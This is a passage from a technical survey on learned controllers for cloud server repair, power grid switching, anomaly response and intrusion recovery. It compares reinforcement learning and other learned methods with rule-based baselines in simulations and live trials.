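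The correction requires the recorded signals to include everything that influenced both the choice of repair and the downtime. This is plausible here because the old rule was a program that read such signals. The records must also contain both actions for similar events, which could become harder to achieve over time. Microsoft retrains Deoxys every week on the previous month's events, so once Deoxys makes nearly all the choices, the records will contain few examples of the repairs it rejects.

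In Microsoft's records, moves had shorter typical downtimes than reboots. Even so, the model estimated that the old rule had made the worse choice in about a third of cases, mostly by choosing a move when a reboot would have been better. Zhang and colleagues condensed the model into a small, readable tree, which first checked whether the server had reported a hardware failure, in which case a move was best. The tree also favoured a reboot for servers with at most one virtual machine and a move for servers with more, because a failed reboot does more harm on a fuller server.

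### When Deoxys gives way to other rules

Deoxys reverts to the old rule when it has little basis for choosing, which it defines as a difference of less than one unit of estimated downtime between the two actions and a confidence interval more than 15 units wide. Microsoft does not disclose how long a unit is. About 2.3% of cases meet both conditions. In a separate randomised test, the fallback left downtime about the same and lowered the rate of interruptions by 18.1%, a surprisingly large effect given how rarely it applies.

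Two further rules can override the model. If a move would save less than one unit of downtime, the system reboots the server instead, to keep spare servers free. If a server has become unhealthy more than ten times in ten days, the system moves its virtual machines and engineers investigate. Later analysis found that over 96% of the servers where this second rule replaced a reboot were prone to errors that a reboot would not have fixed.

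### The production test

From 25 February to 25 June 2023, Microsoft compared Deoxys with the old rule in 23 regions that held about a third of its servers. It randomly assigned each server to one or the other for the whole test, because one repair can affect the next failure on the same machine. The test covered only the 55% of cases that had no clear diagnosis and had outlasted the waiting time. Deoxys handled 802 events and the old rule 845. Under Deoxys, average downtime was 53% lower and yearly interruptions per 100 virtual machines were 49.5% lower.

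Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a simulation or a before-and-after comparison, but it doesn't show how much of the gain required a learned controller. Microsoft also kept a small group of servers where the system always moved the virtual machines. Deoxys reduced downtime by only 24% compared with that group, which had 106 events. Together, these figures imply that always moving the machines would have cut downtime by roughly 38% compared with the old rule. That fixed rule might therefore have delivered most of the improvement, but Microsoft rejected it because it would tie up too many spare servers.

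Deoxys is a learned controller that estimates the effect of a single decision from old records. This is not reinforcement learning, because Deoxys does not maximise a sum of rewards over a series of decisions and never tries an action to learn from the result.

### Learning by live experiment

Narya, Microsoft's earlier system for servers at risk of failing, learns by trying actions. The engineers' original plan treated all of these servers the same way. It blocked new work, moved what it could, waited seven days, forced the remaining virtual machines off and sent the server for repair. About a fifth of Narya's predictions are wrong, and in those cases the plan caused needless interruptions. It also produced no evidence about how well other actions would work.

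Narya first ran randomised experiments, dividing the servers with each kind of warning among several treatments and counting the interruptions that followed. Levy and colleagues found that their expectations were unreliable. For one disk warning, they tested a soft reboot after some encouraging trials, but preliminary checks blocked it on all 51 servers where the system attempted it. The experiments that reached a conclusion took between 12 and 140 days, during which half or more of the servers could receive an inferior treatment.

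Narya can use a bandit method, a simple form of reinforcement learning that treats each choice as separate and gradually shifts towards the actions with the best results. It uses a version called Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution for the average number of interruptions after each action. For each new case, it draws a random number from each distribution and takes the action with the lowest number. Suppose 40 servers had 20 interruptions after one action and another 40 had 10 after a second. Under Narya's formula, leaving aside the lower weight it gives to older results, the first action would still be chosen about 4% of the time. With only four servers in each group and the same interruption rates, it would be chosen 31% of the time. The method therefore experiments less as evidence builds up.

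Narya must wait 10 to 30 days to see the result of each action, so an early mistake in its estimates can affect many decisions before new data correct it. The designers therefore require a minimum number of observations before Narya follows the bandit, and they cap the number of servers it can withdraw from use at once. They also give each action a minimum probability, typically 5–10%, so that Narya can detect when changing conditions make a different action better. For one type of storage delay, doing nothing seemed best until late March 2020, when blocking new work and moving the virtual machines became better.

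Microsoft estimated that Narya reduced interruptions by 26% in March 2020 compared with the original plan, and that always choosing the best action would have reduced them by 35%. Zhang and colleagues later compared Narya with Deoxys on 10,000 simulated failures. Average downtime was 4.8 units with Deoxys and 6.4 with Narya, which also needed 136 events to settle on a policy. Their version of Narya did not use the diagnostic signals that Deoxys used, and Microsoft has not compared the two in production.

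*Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, by Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues, describes Narya's successor, which has run since 2024 and, like Narya, learns from live results. It adds contextual bandits, which take the circumstances of each case into account. Microsoft credits the whole system with a further reduction in reboots of over 36%.

### How switching relieves an overloaded line

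Power grids pose the same kind of problem with many more options. A transmission line that carries too much power heats up and sags. If it then disconnects, its power shifts to other lines and may overload them too. Operators usually respond by redispatching, which means paying some power stations to produce less and others to produce more. Artelys' *Trusted-AI tools to support operators in the Energy Transition* (2026), a slide deck from an optimisation company, puts the 2022 cost of grid congestion to German customers at €4.25 billion. Changing the connections inside a substation costs very little by comparison.

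Suppose substation A has two generators of 150 megawatts each and supplies a city that needs 300. One line runs directly to the city, and a second route passes through substation B. The lines are identical, so the route through B, which uses two of them, impedes the current twice as much and carries half as much power. The direct line therefore carries 200 megawatts and the other route 100. If each line has a limit of 180, the direct line is overloaded. Each generator and line at substation A can connect to either of two metal bars, called busbars, and normally they all share one. To relieve the overload, the operator connects the first generator and the direct line to one busbar, and the second generator and the line to B to the other. Each route then carries 150 megawatts, which is within the limit. But if the direct line later fails, the first generator cannot deliver its power.

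The number of such arrangements grows exponentially with the number of elements (generators, lines and loads) at a substation. If each of n elements connects to one of two busbars, there are 2ⁿ combinations. Swapping the busbars makes no electrical difference, so half of these are duplicates, and one of the rest has everything on the same busbar. That leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split the substation, which is 7 for the four elements at A, 63 for seven elements and 65,535 for seventeen. Combining substations multiplies the totals, so an agent with 65,706 actions and a neighbour with 2,640 have more than 173 million joint choices.

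van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, explain why conventional optimisers struggle. The full problem is NP-hard, which in practice means that the time needed for an exact answer can grow explosively with the size of the grid. Many methods therefore consider only a few substations, simplify the physics or solve for a single moment, although a switch made now affects what is possible hours later.

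### How agents narrow the choice

Most research uses Grid2Op, a simulator from the French grid operator RTE. Every five minutes of simulated time, the controller, usually called an agent, receives data on the grid's flows and connections and may act. By default, it can rearrange only one substation per step and must then wait before changing that substation again. A line that stays overloaded for several steps disconnects automatically. The run ends if any load or generator is disconnected. The usual score is survival, the fraction of the planned period that the grid keeps working.

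Agents seldom search all the possible actions. One team in a 2020 competition first ran a program that tried every action in simulated emergencies and picked the best each time. The team then trained its agent on only the 208 actions the program had picked. Nearly all designs also act only when a line approaches its limit, often at around 95%. Some restore the normal connections once the danger has passed.

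Many agents also simulate actions before choosing one. A neural network ranks the actions, the simulator tests the top few, and the agent takes whichever leaves the lowest load on the most heavily loaded line. The learned policy mainly narrows the search. Hierarchical designs use one policy to choose where to act and another to choose how. Multi-agent designs give each part of the grid its own agent, so each agent has fewer actions to choose from, but the agents have to coordinate.

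### The L2RPN competitions

RTE used these simulations for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, or L2RPN. In the first, in 2019, agents had to run a grid of 14 substations for a month by changing only its connections. In 2020 the organisers moved to 36 and then 118 substations, and added an opponent that disconnected lines without warning. In 2021 they also rewarded agents for calling a human operator in time. By 2022, renewables supplied 40% of the energy in the simulated grid.

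enliteAI won in 2022 with a method based on AlphaZero, a program known for playing chess and Go, which looks ahead through a tree of possible moves. The company combined it with an optimiser for redispatching. According to Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, the combination survived 82% of the time, against 75% for redispatching alone, and cut redispatching costs by 60%.

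Programs without any learning also did well. A system that tested 200 fixed actions in the simulator came second in one of the 2020 contests. In 2022 the second-placed team tried reinforcement learning, found it no better than brute force, and used a brute-force search of 314 actions. The third-placed team tested 1,000 random combinations of line switching and redispatching. A good short list of actions and a fast simulator therefore account for much of what the best agents achieved, although learning helped the winners.

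### RL2Grid and MARL2Grid-TR

Competition entries differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which parts helped. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) therefore turned Grid2Op into a standard set of 39 tasks on grids of 14, 36 and 118 substations. The agent changes connections in 32 tasks and adjusts generators and batteries in the other seven. At the easiest level, it can choose among 50 switching actions, which the researchers selected by testing how long the grid survived after each one.

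On the smallest grid at this level, PPO, the policy-gradient method that VERA also uses, survived 74% of the month. With a rule that kept it idle while all lines were safe, it survived 99%. On the larger grids no method exceeded 29%, even with 50 preselected actions and help from rules. Every training run ended after 48 hours, so longer training might raise these scores. Versions with explicit safety constraints survived for less time and still violated those constraints.

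*MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) divides the same grids among several agents, much as each control centre manages its own zone in real operation. The 118-substation grid has eleven zones for switching. The main method, MAPPO, gives each agent its own PPO policy, and a shared critic helps to train them all. The table gives average survival on two years of test data.

| Controller | Switching, 14 substations | Generators and batteries, 118 substations |
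|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Reconnect lines when possible | not tested | 0.34 |
| PPO, one agent for the whole grid | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| MAPPO, several agents | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Dividing the grid helped with switching, where it broke up a huge set of actions. For generators and batteries, where the number of controls grows only in line with the equipment, the benefit did not last. MAPPO, which uses multiple agents, learned faster at first, but the single agent overtook it after about ten million training steps.

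The idle rule that raised PPO's score in RL2Grid lowered the score when several agents were learning to switch together, and survival fell to about 20%. Long idle periods gave the agents few chances to train together. A rule that helps one controller may need to be tested again when several controllers share a network.

MAPPO failed at the switching task on the 118-substation grid, and Marchesini and colleagues give four reasons. Useful sequences of actions are extremely rare among the many possible ones. An action that relieves one zone can overload a distant line in another. Each agent observes only its own zone and receives penalties late, which makes it hard to link a penalty to the action that caused it. Finally, early random mistakes often put the grid in a state from which it cannot recover, which ends the training episode early.

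These simulations are also easier than real operation because they do not check every possible failure. Operators normally keep a grid secure against the loss of any single component, a standard called N−1, while the benchmarks disconnect some lines at random. The benchmarks also use synthetic data and leave out fast electrical disturbances and some limits on real switches.

### In the control room

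People still make the switching decisions in the control rooms for which there is evidence. TenneT, the Dutch transmission grid operator, uses a tool called GridOptions that recommends actions to its operators but does not carry them out. *Network Topology Optimisation*, from Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, expects such software to become a daily aid because manual search gets harder when two or three switching actions have to work together. When NESO reviewed the field, it found only a handful of operators in the early stages of applying machine learning to the problem. The tools it examined were not connected to the operators' control systems.

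Research projects have moved closer to the control room in 2026. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, presents open-source assistants that a European project developed with RTE and TenneT. In February they were still being tested, and integration on a virtual machine at RTE was planned for April. The project also includes software that predicts when an agent is about to fail. In September Jendrian (2026) offered a live demonstration of agents trained with N−1 checks on a public test network, which propose switching actions after a fault. According to Artelys, runner-up in the 2023 competition, the main obstacle to moving models from competition to control room is the data needed to train, validate and run them.

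Forecast errors are a further difficulty. Fuxjäger and colleagues used their agent to plan about 245 simulated days with congestion. Combining switching with redispatching left less congestion than redispatching alone and required a fifth as much redispatching. They then tested plans that used only switching, with wind power that differed from the forecast by 10–25%. Over three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion, but a small minority made it much worse than doing nothing. An operator who approves such a plan would need to know which actions depend on an accurate forecast.

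Automatic control has gone further where the action sets a quantity that can soon be adjusted again. Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, reports that AI now deploys its control energy (the reserve power that balances supply and demand) completely automatically, while a human operator keeps an overview of the grid.

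## How does a controller flag anomalies and decide when to act?

A controller detects an anomaly by judging whether something is wrong with a node, then separately decides whether the likely fault is worth acting on now, given what the action would interrupt. Detection does not change the node, so engineers can train a detector on past measurements and check its output against what happened later. Reinforcement learning adds little to detection and is better suited to response, where each choice affects what happens next. A restart may clear a fault or interrupt a healthy service, while waiting provides another reading but gives a real fault time to do more damage. Belter and Głąbowski make a similar distinction for digital twins, which can predict what an action would do but cannot determine whether it should go ahead under current conditions.

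### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 10 of a network's 10,000 nodes are faulty, and a detector catches 99% of faulty nodes but wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. It will flag about 10 faulty nodes and about 100 healthy ones, so about 9% of its flags will be correct. A controller that restarted every flagged node would interrupt about 100 healthy nodes to fix 10. This happens even with an accurate detector because healthy nodes outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1.

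A faulty node is 99 times as likely to raise a flag as a healthy one, so each independent flag multiplies the odds of a fault by 99. The first flag raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:10. A second raises them to almost 10:1, a probability of 91%. A controller that waits for two flags would restart about one healthy node instead of 100, but miss 2% of faults instead of 1%.

The 91% figure holds only if errors in the two flags are independent, which is rarely true of repeated flags from one sensor. If half of the false flags had a lasting cause, such as a badly calibrated sensor, about 50 healthy nodes would raise a second flag, and the probability of a fault after two flags would be only 16%. Further readings from the same sensor would barely raise that probability.

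*SecODD* (2026), a paper on operating limits for automated cyber defence, describes a scenario in which an agent notices mass file renaming on an important server, takes it for ransomware and cuts the server off. The renaming is part of an approved migration, so the agent has disrupted a customer service unnecessarily. More renamed files would only have made the agent more confident in its mistake. The paper proposes requiring two independent signs of ransomware, and reducing the agent's authority when it has no information about planned changes.

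Base rates also affect how to read published accuracy figures. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that investigate security alerts, tested one agent on 475 real incidents and 319 false alarms. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real incidents but also accepted 85 of the false alarms as real, so about 84% of the alerts it accepted were real. If only 1% of incoming alerts were real, that share would fall below 4% at the same error rates.

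### From flags to a belief

A controller cannot observe directly whether a node is faulty, so it faces a partially observable Markov decision process. It can keep a belief b, the probability that the node is faulty given all readings and actions so far. If the controller has not intervened, it updates the belief in two steps. First it allows for a new fault, where p is the chance that a healthy node has developed one since the last reading:

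b̂ = b + (1 − b)p

Then it applies Bayes' rule to the new observation o:

new b = P(o ∣ faulty)b̂ ÷ [P(o ∣ faulty)b̂ + P(o ∣ healthy)(1 − b̂)]

In the example, assuming no new faults occur, one flag raises the probability that the node is faulty from 0.1% to 9%, and a second independent flag raises it to 91%. If the second reading is normal, the probability falls back to 0.1%. The second reading is therefore very informative, but a faulty node keeps running while the controller waits for it.

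*Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024) models this choice for servers that an attacker may have taken over. Recovering a server carries a penalty of 1, whether or not it needed recovery, and leaving a compromised server alone carries a penalty of η per step. If b is the probability that the server is compromised, the expected penalty for waiting one step is ηb. Counting only the current step, recovery is therefore better once b exceeds 1/η. With η = 5, the threshold is 20%, and the controller in the example would wait after one flag and restart the server after two. With η = 20, the threshold is 5%, and one flag from the same detector would be enough.

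Future steps lower the threshold further, because a compromised server left alone will probably still be compromised at the next step. The full rule is to recover when

b ≥ (1 − W) ÷ η

where W is the extra future cost to expect after waiting, compared with recovering now. Hammar and Stadler proved that a threshold on the belief is the best policy under certain conditions, chiefly that high alert counts are more likely on compromised servers. A higher belief makes waiting more expensive but leaves the price of recovery unchanged, so the controller switches from waiting to recovering at a single point. If the system also recovers every server on a schedule, the threshold rises as the next scheduled recovery approaches, because an early recovery then gains less time.

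Choosing between continuing and acting is an optimal stopping problem. In *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, Hammar and Stadler (2021) let a defender revoke user certificates, then block suspicious addresses, and finally block all outside traffic. Under a similar condition on the alerts, the threshold for acting never falls from one action to the next, so cutting off every customer needs at least as much evidence as the milder steps. The controller has to learn only the three thresholds. Training creates two versions of them, shifted slightly in opposite directions, simulates an attack with each, and moves towards the version that scored better. The best threshold can be below one half. In a small example in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021), the defender should act once the estimated probability of an intrusion reaches 0.357.

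Once designers know the best policy is a threshold, they may not need general reinforcement learning. With a recovery scheduled every five steps, a simple search over thresholds matched the best possible average cost, 0.12, in about a minute. PPO took 28 minutes and only got the average down to 0.18.

One fixed threshold may still be too rigid when conditions change. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) presents a method that sets an explicit limit on false repairs and adjusts how readily the controller asks a person for help. On a benchmark, this method made 39% fewer false repairs than a strong fixed-threshold method and 17% fewer unnecessary requests for help.

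### Local recovery and a central count of replicas

TOLERANCE, a 2024 design by Hammar and Stadler, divides the response between two levels. Several nodes run copies of the same service, which gives correct answers as long as no more than f nodes are compromised or crashed at once. If up to k nodes may recover at the same time, the service needs at least 2f + 1 + k nodes, or four when f and k are both 1.

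Each node has its own controller, which reads security alerts, updates its belief and recovers the node when the belief crosses the threshold. Recovery replaces the node's software and copies the service's data from other replicas. A central controller collects the beliefs, estimates how many nodes are healthy, removes nodes that stop reporting and decides when to add one. It aims to use as few nodes as possible while keeping the service available for a required share of the time. Its best policy also uses thresholds, but on the number of healthy nodes, and sometimes chooses between two thresholds at random. According to *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), which covers the design at greater length, earlier systems that adjusted their number of replicas relied on time-outs and static rules.

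The researchers tested the design on a cluster of 13 machines, with ten types of intrusion and one decision a minute. The table shows results for a service that started with three nodes. Policies that use scheduled recoveries ran them every 15 minutes.

| Policy | Time the service was available | Average delay before recovery | Share of minutes with a recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level control | 99% | 1.4 minutes | 9% |
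| Scheduled recovery | 97% | 6.1 minutes | 6.5% |
| Scheduled recovery, adding nodes after many alerts | 95% | 5.4 minutes | 5% |
| No recovery | 8% | no recovery | 0% |

Two-level control responded about four times as fast as a timer, but it also recovered nodes more often, and availability was only two percentage points higher. With nine starting nodes, availability was 99% with the timer and 100% with two-level control. The gaps were far larger in tests without scheduled recoveries, but in those tests the timer-based policies never recovered a node. Adjusting the number of nodes helped mainly when crashes were frequent.

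The design keeps scheduled recoveries to catch intrusions that raise few alerts. Its main weakness is that an attacker could trigger false alerts to cause needless recoveries. The cap of k simultaneous recoveries would keep the whole service from restarting at once, but the belief update would still be wrong because it assumes that alerts follow fixed probabilities. Hammar and Stadler expect that defending against such an attacker will require game theory.

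### CSLE: from emulation to simulation and back

To update its belief, a controller needs to know how often healthy and compromised nodes produce each kind of alert. Hammar (2026), in *CSLE*, presents a platform that measures these probabilities and uses them to train controllers. It works in a cycle:

1. The platform builds an emulated copy of the target system, which runs the same software on virtual machines and network links.
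2. Scripted attackers and artificial customers use this copy while the platform records alerts and other measurements.
3. The platform fits a mathematical model to the measurements, such as a Markov decision process.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a policy in a simulation of that model. An action that takes minutes in the emulated system takes milliseconds here.
5. The policy then runs in the emulated system. If it performs poorly, the researchers collect more data and repeat the cycle.

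In the recovery use case, a safe replica has a 20% chance of being compromised at each step, plus 20 percentage points for every compromised neighbour. The controller loses 2 points for each compromised replica it leaves alone and 1 point for each needless recovery. If b is the controller's estimate of the probability that a replica is compromised, the expected loss at the current step is 2b for waiting and 1 − b for recovering, so recovery is better when b exceeds one third. The trained controller also simulates what may follow each option, since one compromised replica endangers its neighbours. In the replication use case, PPO learns when to add a replica so that the service meets its availability target with as few additions as possible.

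In both cases, rewards levelled off during training and were only slightly lower in the emulated system than in the simulation. Hammar also reports that the learned policies clearly outperformed static ones. For recovery, the static policy replaced a component after any alert of medium or higher priority from Snort, a common intrusion detector. This is close to restarting a node after a single flag, so it was a weak baseline. The results are average rewards over five runs and do not measure how much downtime an operator would save. Hammar did not test the policies in production, for safety and operational reasons.

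The cycle depends on the fitted model being close to the real system. Hammar proves that the gap between predicted and actual total reward is at most

αγβ ÷ (1 − γ)²

where α limits the error in the transition probabilities and β is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, the limit is 99β. No policy can earn more than 100β in total, so this guarantee says almost nothing in practice. A direct test was more encouraging. Hammar changed the attack probability in the simulation while keeping it at 1% in the emulated system. The predicted rewards changed noticeably, but the resulting policies performed about equally well in the emulated system. This test covered only a use case about blocking traffic, not recovery or replication.

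### Automated response in production

In production, the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that monitors language-model training on thousands of graphics processors, where one bad machine can stall the whole job. In three months it identified 38,236 failures with clear error signals and 5,948 without. When the system cannot quickly find the faulty machine, it removes a whole group of suspects and replaces them with standby machines that have already passed checks. Some of the removed machines may be healthy, but searching for the exact cause could leave thousands of processors idle. One job on 9,600 processors spent up to 97% of three months doing productive work.

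A separate test can provide a second, more independent flag. *Guard* (2026) describes a production system that continuously monitors training clusters and tests for slow nodes offline. Once the platform in *SIGMA* (2025) confirms a fault, it isolates the node and moves the affected jobs without human involvement. A replacement node must pass tests before it receives work. The response follows a fixed playbook, so automatic repair does not require a learned response policy.

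Language-model agents now handle some incidents from diagnosis to repair. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, reports that agents in Microsoft's Azure network resolve over 90% of incidents with well-understood causes without human intervention. They make needless repairs in under 5% of cases, and none of these repairs visibly affected customers. Malik does not give the number of cases behind these percentages. The rate of needless repairs cannot be compared with the false-alarm rate of a detector that scans every node, because the agents start from reported incidents, where real faults are much more common. Fixed checks block actions that could affect too many devices, and the system reverses a repair if later health checks fail.

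Other production systems leave the repair to people. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a system that cut a gaming platform's alerts from 300,000 a day to about 15,000, reducing the constant alarms that tire operators. Each minute, it decides with 98% accuracy whether the remaining alerts need an engineer. That still means about 29 wrong decisions a day, and the accuracy figure does not show how many are missed incidents and how many are needless calls. At Lenovo, the diagnostic system in *OpsAgent* (2025) processed 10,492 incidents in 53 days and cut the time for a typical diagnosis from about two and a half hours to 126 seconds. Google's *AI in SRE* describes nightly evaluations that test whether agents are ready for incident work.

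### How acting on flags corrupts later training data

Once a controller acts on a flag, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. A node that was restarted in time looks the same in the records as one that never needed a restart. In the example of 10,000 nodes, suppose the operator restarts all 110 flagged nodes and records them as failures. Every flag would then look correct in the records, although only 9% were. About 100 of the failure labels would be false, and a detector trained on them will learn to repeat the same false alarms.

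*Why does Prediction Accuracy Decrease over Time?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found this problem at Microsoft Azure. It measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of failures caught. When models were retrained weekly, their score for predicting node failures fell from 78% to 57% over four weeks. Models retrained with the true outcomes, which operators normally cannot know, still scored 72% in the last week. Corrupted labels therefore seem to account for most of the decline, and changes in the network for the rest.

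Leaving flagged nodes out of the training data removes many of the real failures. In one public set of disk records, only 19% of failures would have kept a label that was certain. Li and colleagues instead count each flagged node as both a failure and a healthy node, with weights based on an early check of how often flags were right. If 80% were right, each flagged node counts 0.8 as a failure and 0.2 as healthy. On Azure, this method averaged 69%, compared with 62% when they dropped the flagged nodes and 73% with the true outcomes. The weights may become wrong as the detector or the network changes.

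The true outcomes for Azure came from a five-week A/B test. Outside such a test, an operator can learn them by leaving a random sample of flagged nodes alone, much as Narya still occasionally tries each available action. The risk is that some of those nodes really are about to fail. In the example, leaving one flagged node in ten alone would leave 11 untreated. About one would be faulty and the other ten healthy, so the operator would learn that most of the flags were false.

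## Do learned controllers outperform the rules they would replace?

Researchers compare learned controllers with existing rules in simulators, on recorded traffic or in live trials, and the results differ widely. Gains often reach tens of percent in simulation but are usually a few percent or less in live trials. The live gains come mostly from systems in which the learned component has a limited role.

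### What each kind of test can show

A simulator benchmark gives both controllers exactly the same demand, so neither can benefit from an easier workload, and researchers can easily run it thousands of times. But its result applies only to the simulator. According to Khilji and colleagues, current benchmarks for cloud services model queues and job arrivals but leave out component failures, very short bursts of load and programs that slow each other down on a shared machine.

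Replaying recorded traffic tests a controller on real demand, but researchers must still estimate the results of actions the old rule never took, and those estimates can be badly wrong. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, built a simulated market with six pricing policies of known value, then ranked the policies from logs alone. When the logs came from random discounts, a standard method's ranking had a correlation of −0.04 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best policy never offered a discount, so its customers stopped expecting one, and random discounting rarely produced such customers. With logs from seven different past policies, the correlation rose to 0.70. Similarly, logs from an old autoscaler that never let a long queue form contain no data on what happens when one does.

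A randomised live trial assigns users or machines to controllers at random, so any difference in results comes from the controllers or from luck, and statistics can limit how much of it to attribute to luck. Microsoft used such a trial to show that Deoxys halved downtime compared with the old rule. But a trial covers only the months in which it runs and provides little evidence about rare disasters.

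Years of production use expose a controller to conditions that a trial missed, and suggest that the operator finds it worth maintaining. But once every machine has switched to the new controller, nobody can tell how the old rule would have performed. The best evidence would come from a system in daily use that keeps a small random share of machines on the old rule.

### Nine predictions about disturbances

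Much of the published evidence for learned control of cloud services comes from simulators. In June 2026 Khilji and colleagues re-examined three influential systems. DeepRM, from 2016, assigns jobs to machines, Decima schedules the stages of large computations, and an autoscaler that Rossi and colleagues published in 2019 changes the number and size of a service's containers.

The usual explanation for why learned controllers are absent from production is that they cope badly with late measurements, changing workloads and other customers' programs. The researchers turned this into nine predictions, each that a particular learned controller would do worse than a conventional rule under a particular disturbance. Before running any simulation with disturbances, they wrote down the predictions and fixed the rule, the score, the strength of the disturbance and the statistical test, so that they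 could not later pick the comparison that suited them.

One disturbance delayed the measurements. Another made very long jobs more common. The last altered the learned controller's inputs slightly to mislead it, while the rule got the true values. Each test had 30 paired runs in which both controllers received the same workload. The table shows the learned controller's average lead over the rule that came with its simulator. A negative number means the rule did better, and each column has its own unit.

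| Condition | DeepRM (job slowdown) | Rossi autoscaler (cost) | Decima (job completion time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | +24.5 | −85.8 | 3.0% better |
| Late measurements | +195.7 | +965.1 | +716,396 |
| More very long jobs | +91.8 | −106.0 | +8,044 |
| Misleading inputs | +23.6 | −91.0 | +2,001 |

Seven of the nine predictions failed. The other two held only because the threshold rule, which was already beating Rossi's autoscaler, stayed ahead.

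These results do not show that learned controllers are robust, because some of the rules they were compared with had broken down. DeepRM was compared with a rule for packing jobs onto machines that did nothing in 68.6% of steps when its measurements were late. The rule did nothing because of how the test handled outdated decisions, and handling them differently shrank DeepRM's lead by 63%. Decima's lead under delay depended on the amount of delay. At a quarter of the original delay, a static division of the machines finished jobs sooner than Decima in 24 of 30 pairs.

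The tests also measured which controller was ahead, not how much each one's performance had dropped. Misleading inputs reduced DeepRM's lead slightly, from 24.5 to 23.6, but the prediction still counted as failed. Those inputs changed DeepRM's preferred action in about 70% of states but hardly affected the average outcome, and the researchers could not establish why. They used a simple method to choose the inputs, so a search for the worst case might find more damaging ones.

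Whether a controller kept learning while it ran could also reverse a result. Under delay, Rossi's autoscaler beat the threshold rule by 965.1 cost units when it kept learning, as it normally does, but lost by 233.7 with learning switched off.

### How the choice of rival changes the result

The lead of 965 arises because the threshold rule overreacts when its measurements are out of date. When load rises, the rule adds copies of the service. If its measurements are ten seconds old, they still show the overload, so it adds more. Once the measurements reflect the added copies, the service looks idle, and the rule removes copies until the service is overloaded again. In the simulation, the rule swung between the smallest and largest numbers of copies allowed, and load repeatedly reached about three times the safe level.

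Kubernetes' standard autoscaler damps these swings by ignoring small deviations and taking the past five minutes into account. Khilji and colleagues repeated the tests with a controller built to the same specification. The learned autoscaler's lead under delay fell from 965 cost units to 23, and it lost by 32 to 52 units in the other three conditions. When the researchers raised the Kubernetes-style controller's target for processor use from 50% to 60% or more, the learned autoscaler also lost under delay.

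Rossi and colleagues compared their autoscaler with fixed allocations and other learned versions. They did not test it against the threshold rule in their own simulator, and they never claimed a lead of 965 units.

Their cost score also gave little weight to configuration changes, which counted for only 0.01, compared with 0.90 for missed service targets and 0.09 for the cost of machines. Without any disturbance, the learned autoscaler made about 1,500 changes in each test window, while the threshold rule made 56. An operator might object strongly to that many changes, but they barely affect the score. Khilji and colleagues therefore recommend reporting missed targets, configuration changes, overloads and the longest delays separately.

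Nobody can check Decima's reported 21% gain from its released code, because the code omits the baselines behind that figure. The code does include a simulator with two simple rules, where Khilji and colleagues could reproduce a gain of only 3.0% over the stronger rule. This lower figure does not refute the 21%, which came from a real cluster.

The researchers also tested Decima against a scheduler that favours the job with the least work left, which they considered a stronger baseline. Decima beat it under every condition, but by far larger margins than it beat the static division of machines. With misleading inputs, the margin was about 150,000 over this scheduler and 2,001 over the static division. The scheduler therefore seems to have been the weaker baseline in practice, and beating it adds little to the case for Decima.

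### Puffer: a live trial in video streaming

Video streaming offers an earlier comparison under real conditions. A streaming service divides video into chunks a few seconds long and stores each one at several quality levels. A controller picks the level for each chunk. If the level is too high for the connection, the viewer's buffer empties and the video stalls.

For *Learning in situ* (2020), Yan, Ayers and colleagues built Puffer, a free website for watching live television that randomly assigns each visit to a controller. Viewers did not know which controller they had. The main trial ran for eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams totaling 13.1 years of video.

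| Controller | How it chooses | Time stalled | Picture quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based rule | Looks at how much video the viewer has in reserve | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Model-predictive control | Plans ahead from recent connection speeds | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| Cautious model-predictive control | The same, with lower speed estimates | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |
| Pensieve | Policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
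| Fugu | Plans ahead from a learned forecast of each chunk's delivery time | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |

In its developers' tests, Pensieve beat the buffer-based rule and both versions of model-predictive control. In the trial on Puffer, its picture quality was worse than the buffer-based rule's, and its advantage in stalls was within the margin of error. Retraining it on connection speeds from Puffer did not help. Pensieve was at some disadvantage in the trial because it optimizes for a high data rate, while the other controllers used the same measure of picture quality as the trial.

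Fugu was the only controller to beat the simple rule clearly on both measures. It uses learning only to forecast how long each chunk will take to arrive, which can be checked once the chunk arrives. A conventional optimiser then uses the forecast to choose the video quality. Fugu also needed training data from real viewers. In a preprint of the same study, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) reported that a version trained on an emulated network performed worse on real connections than every other controller.

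The trial also showed how much data it takes to detect a small improvement. Only 4% of streams stalled, so a few bad connections could change an average. Even with at least 2.5 years of video per controller, the margin of error on stall time was 13–21%. Margins usually shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so reducing one from 17% to 5% would take about twelve times as much data, or 29 years of video per controller. Serious power grid outages are much rarer than stalls, so a difference in outage rates is even harder to detect.

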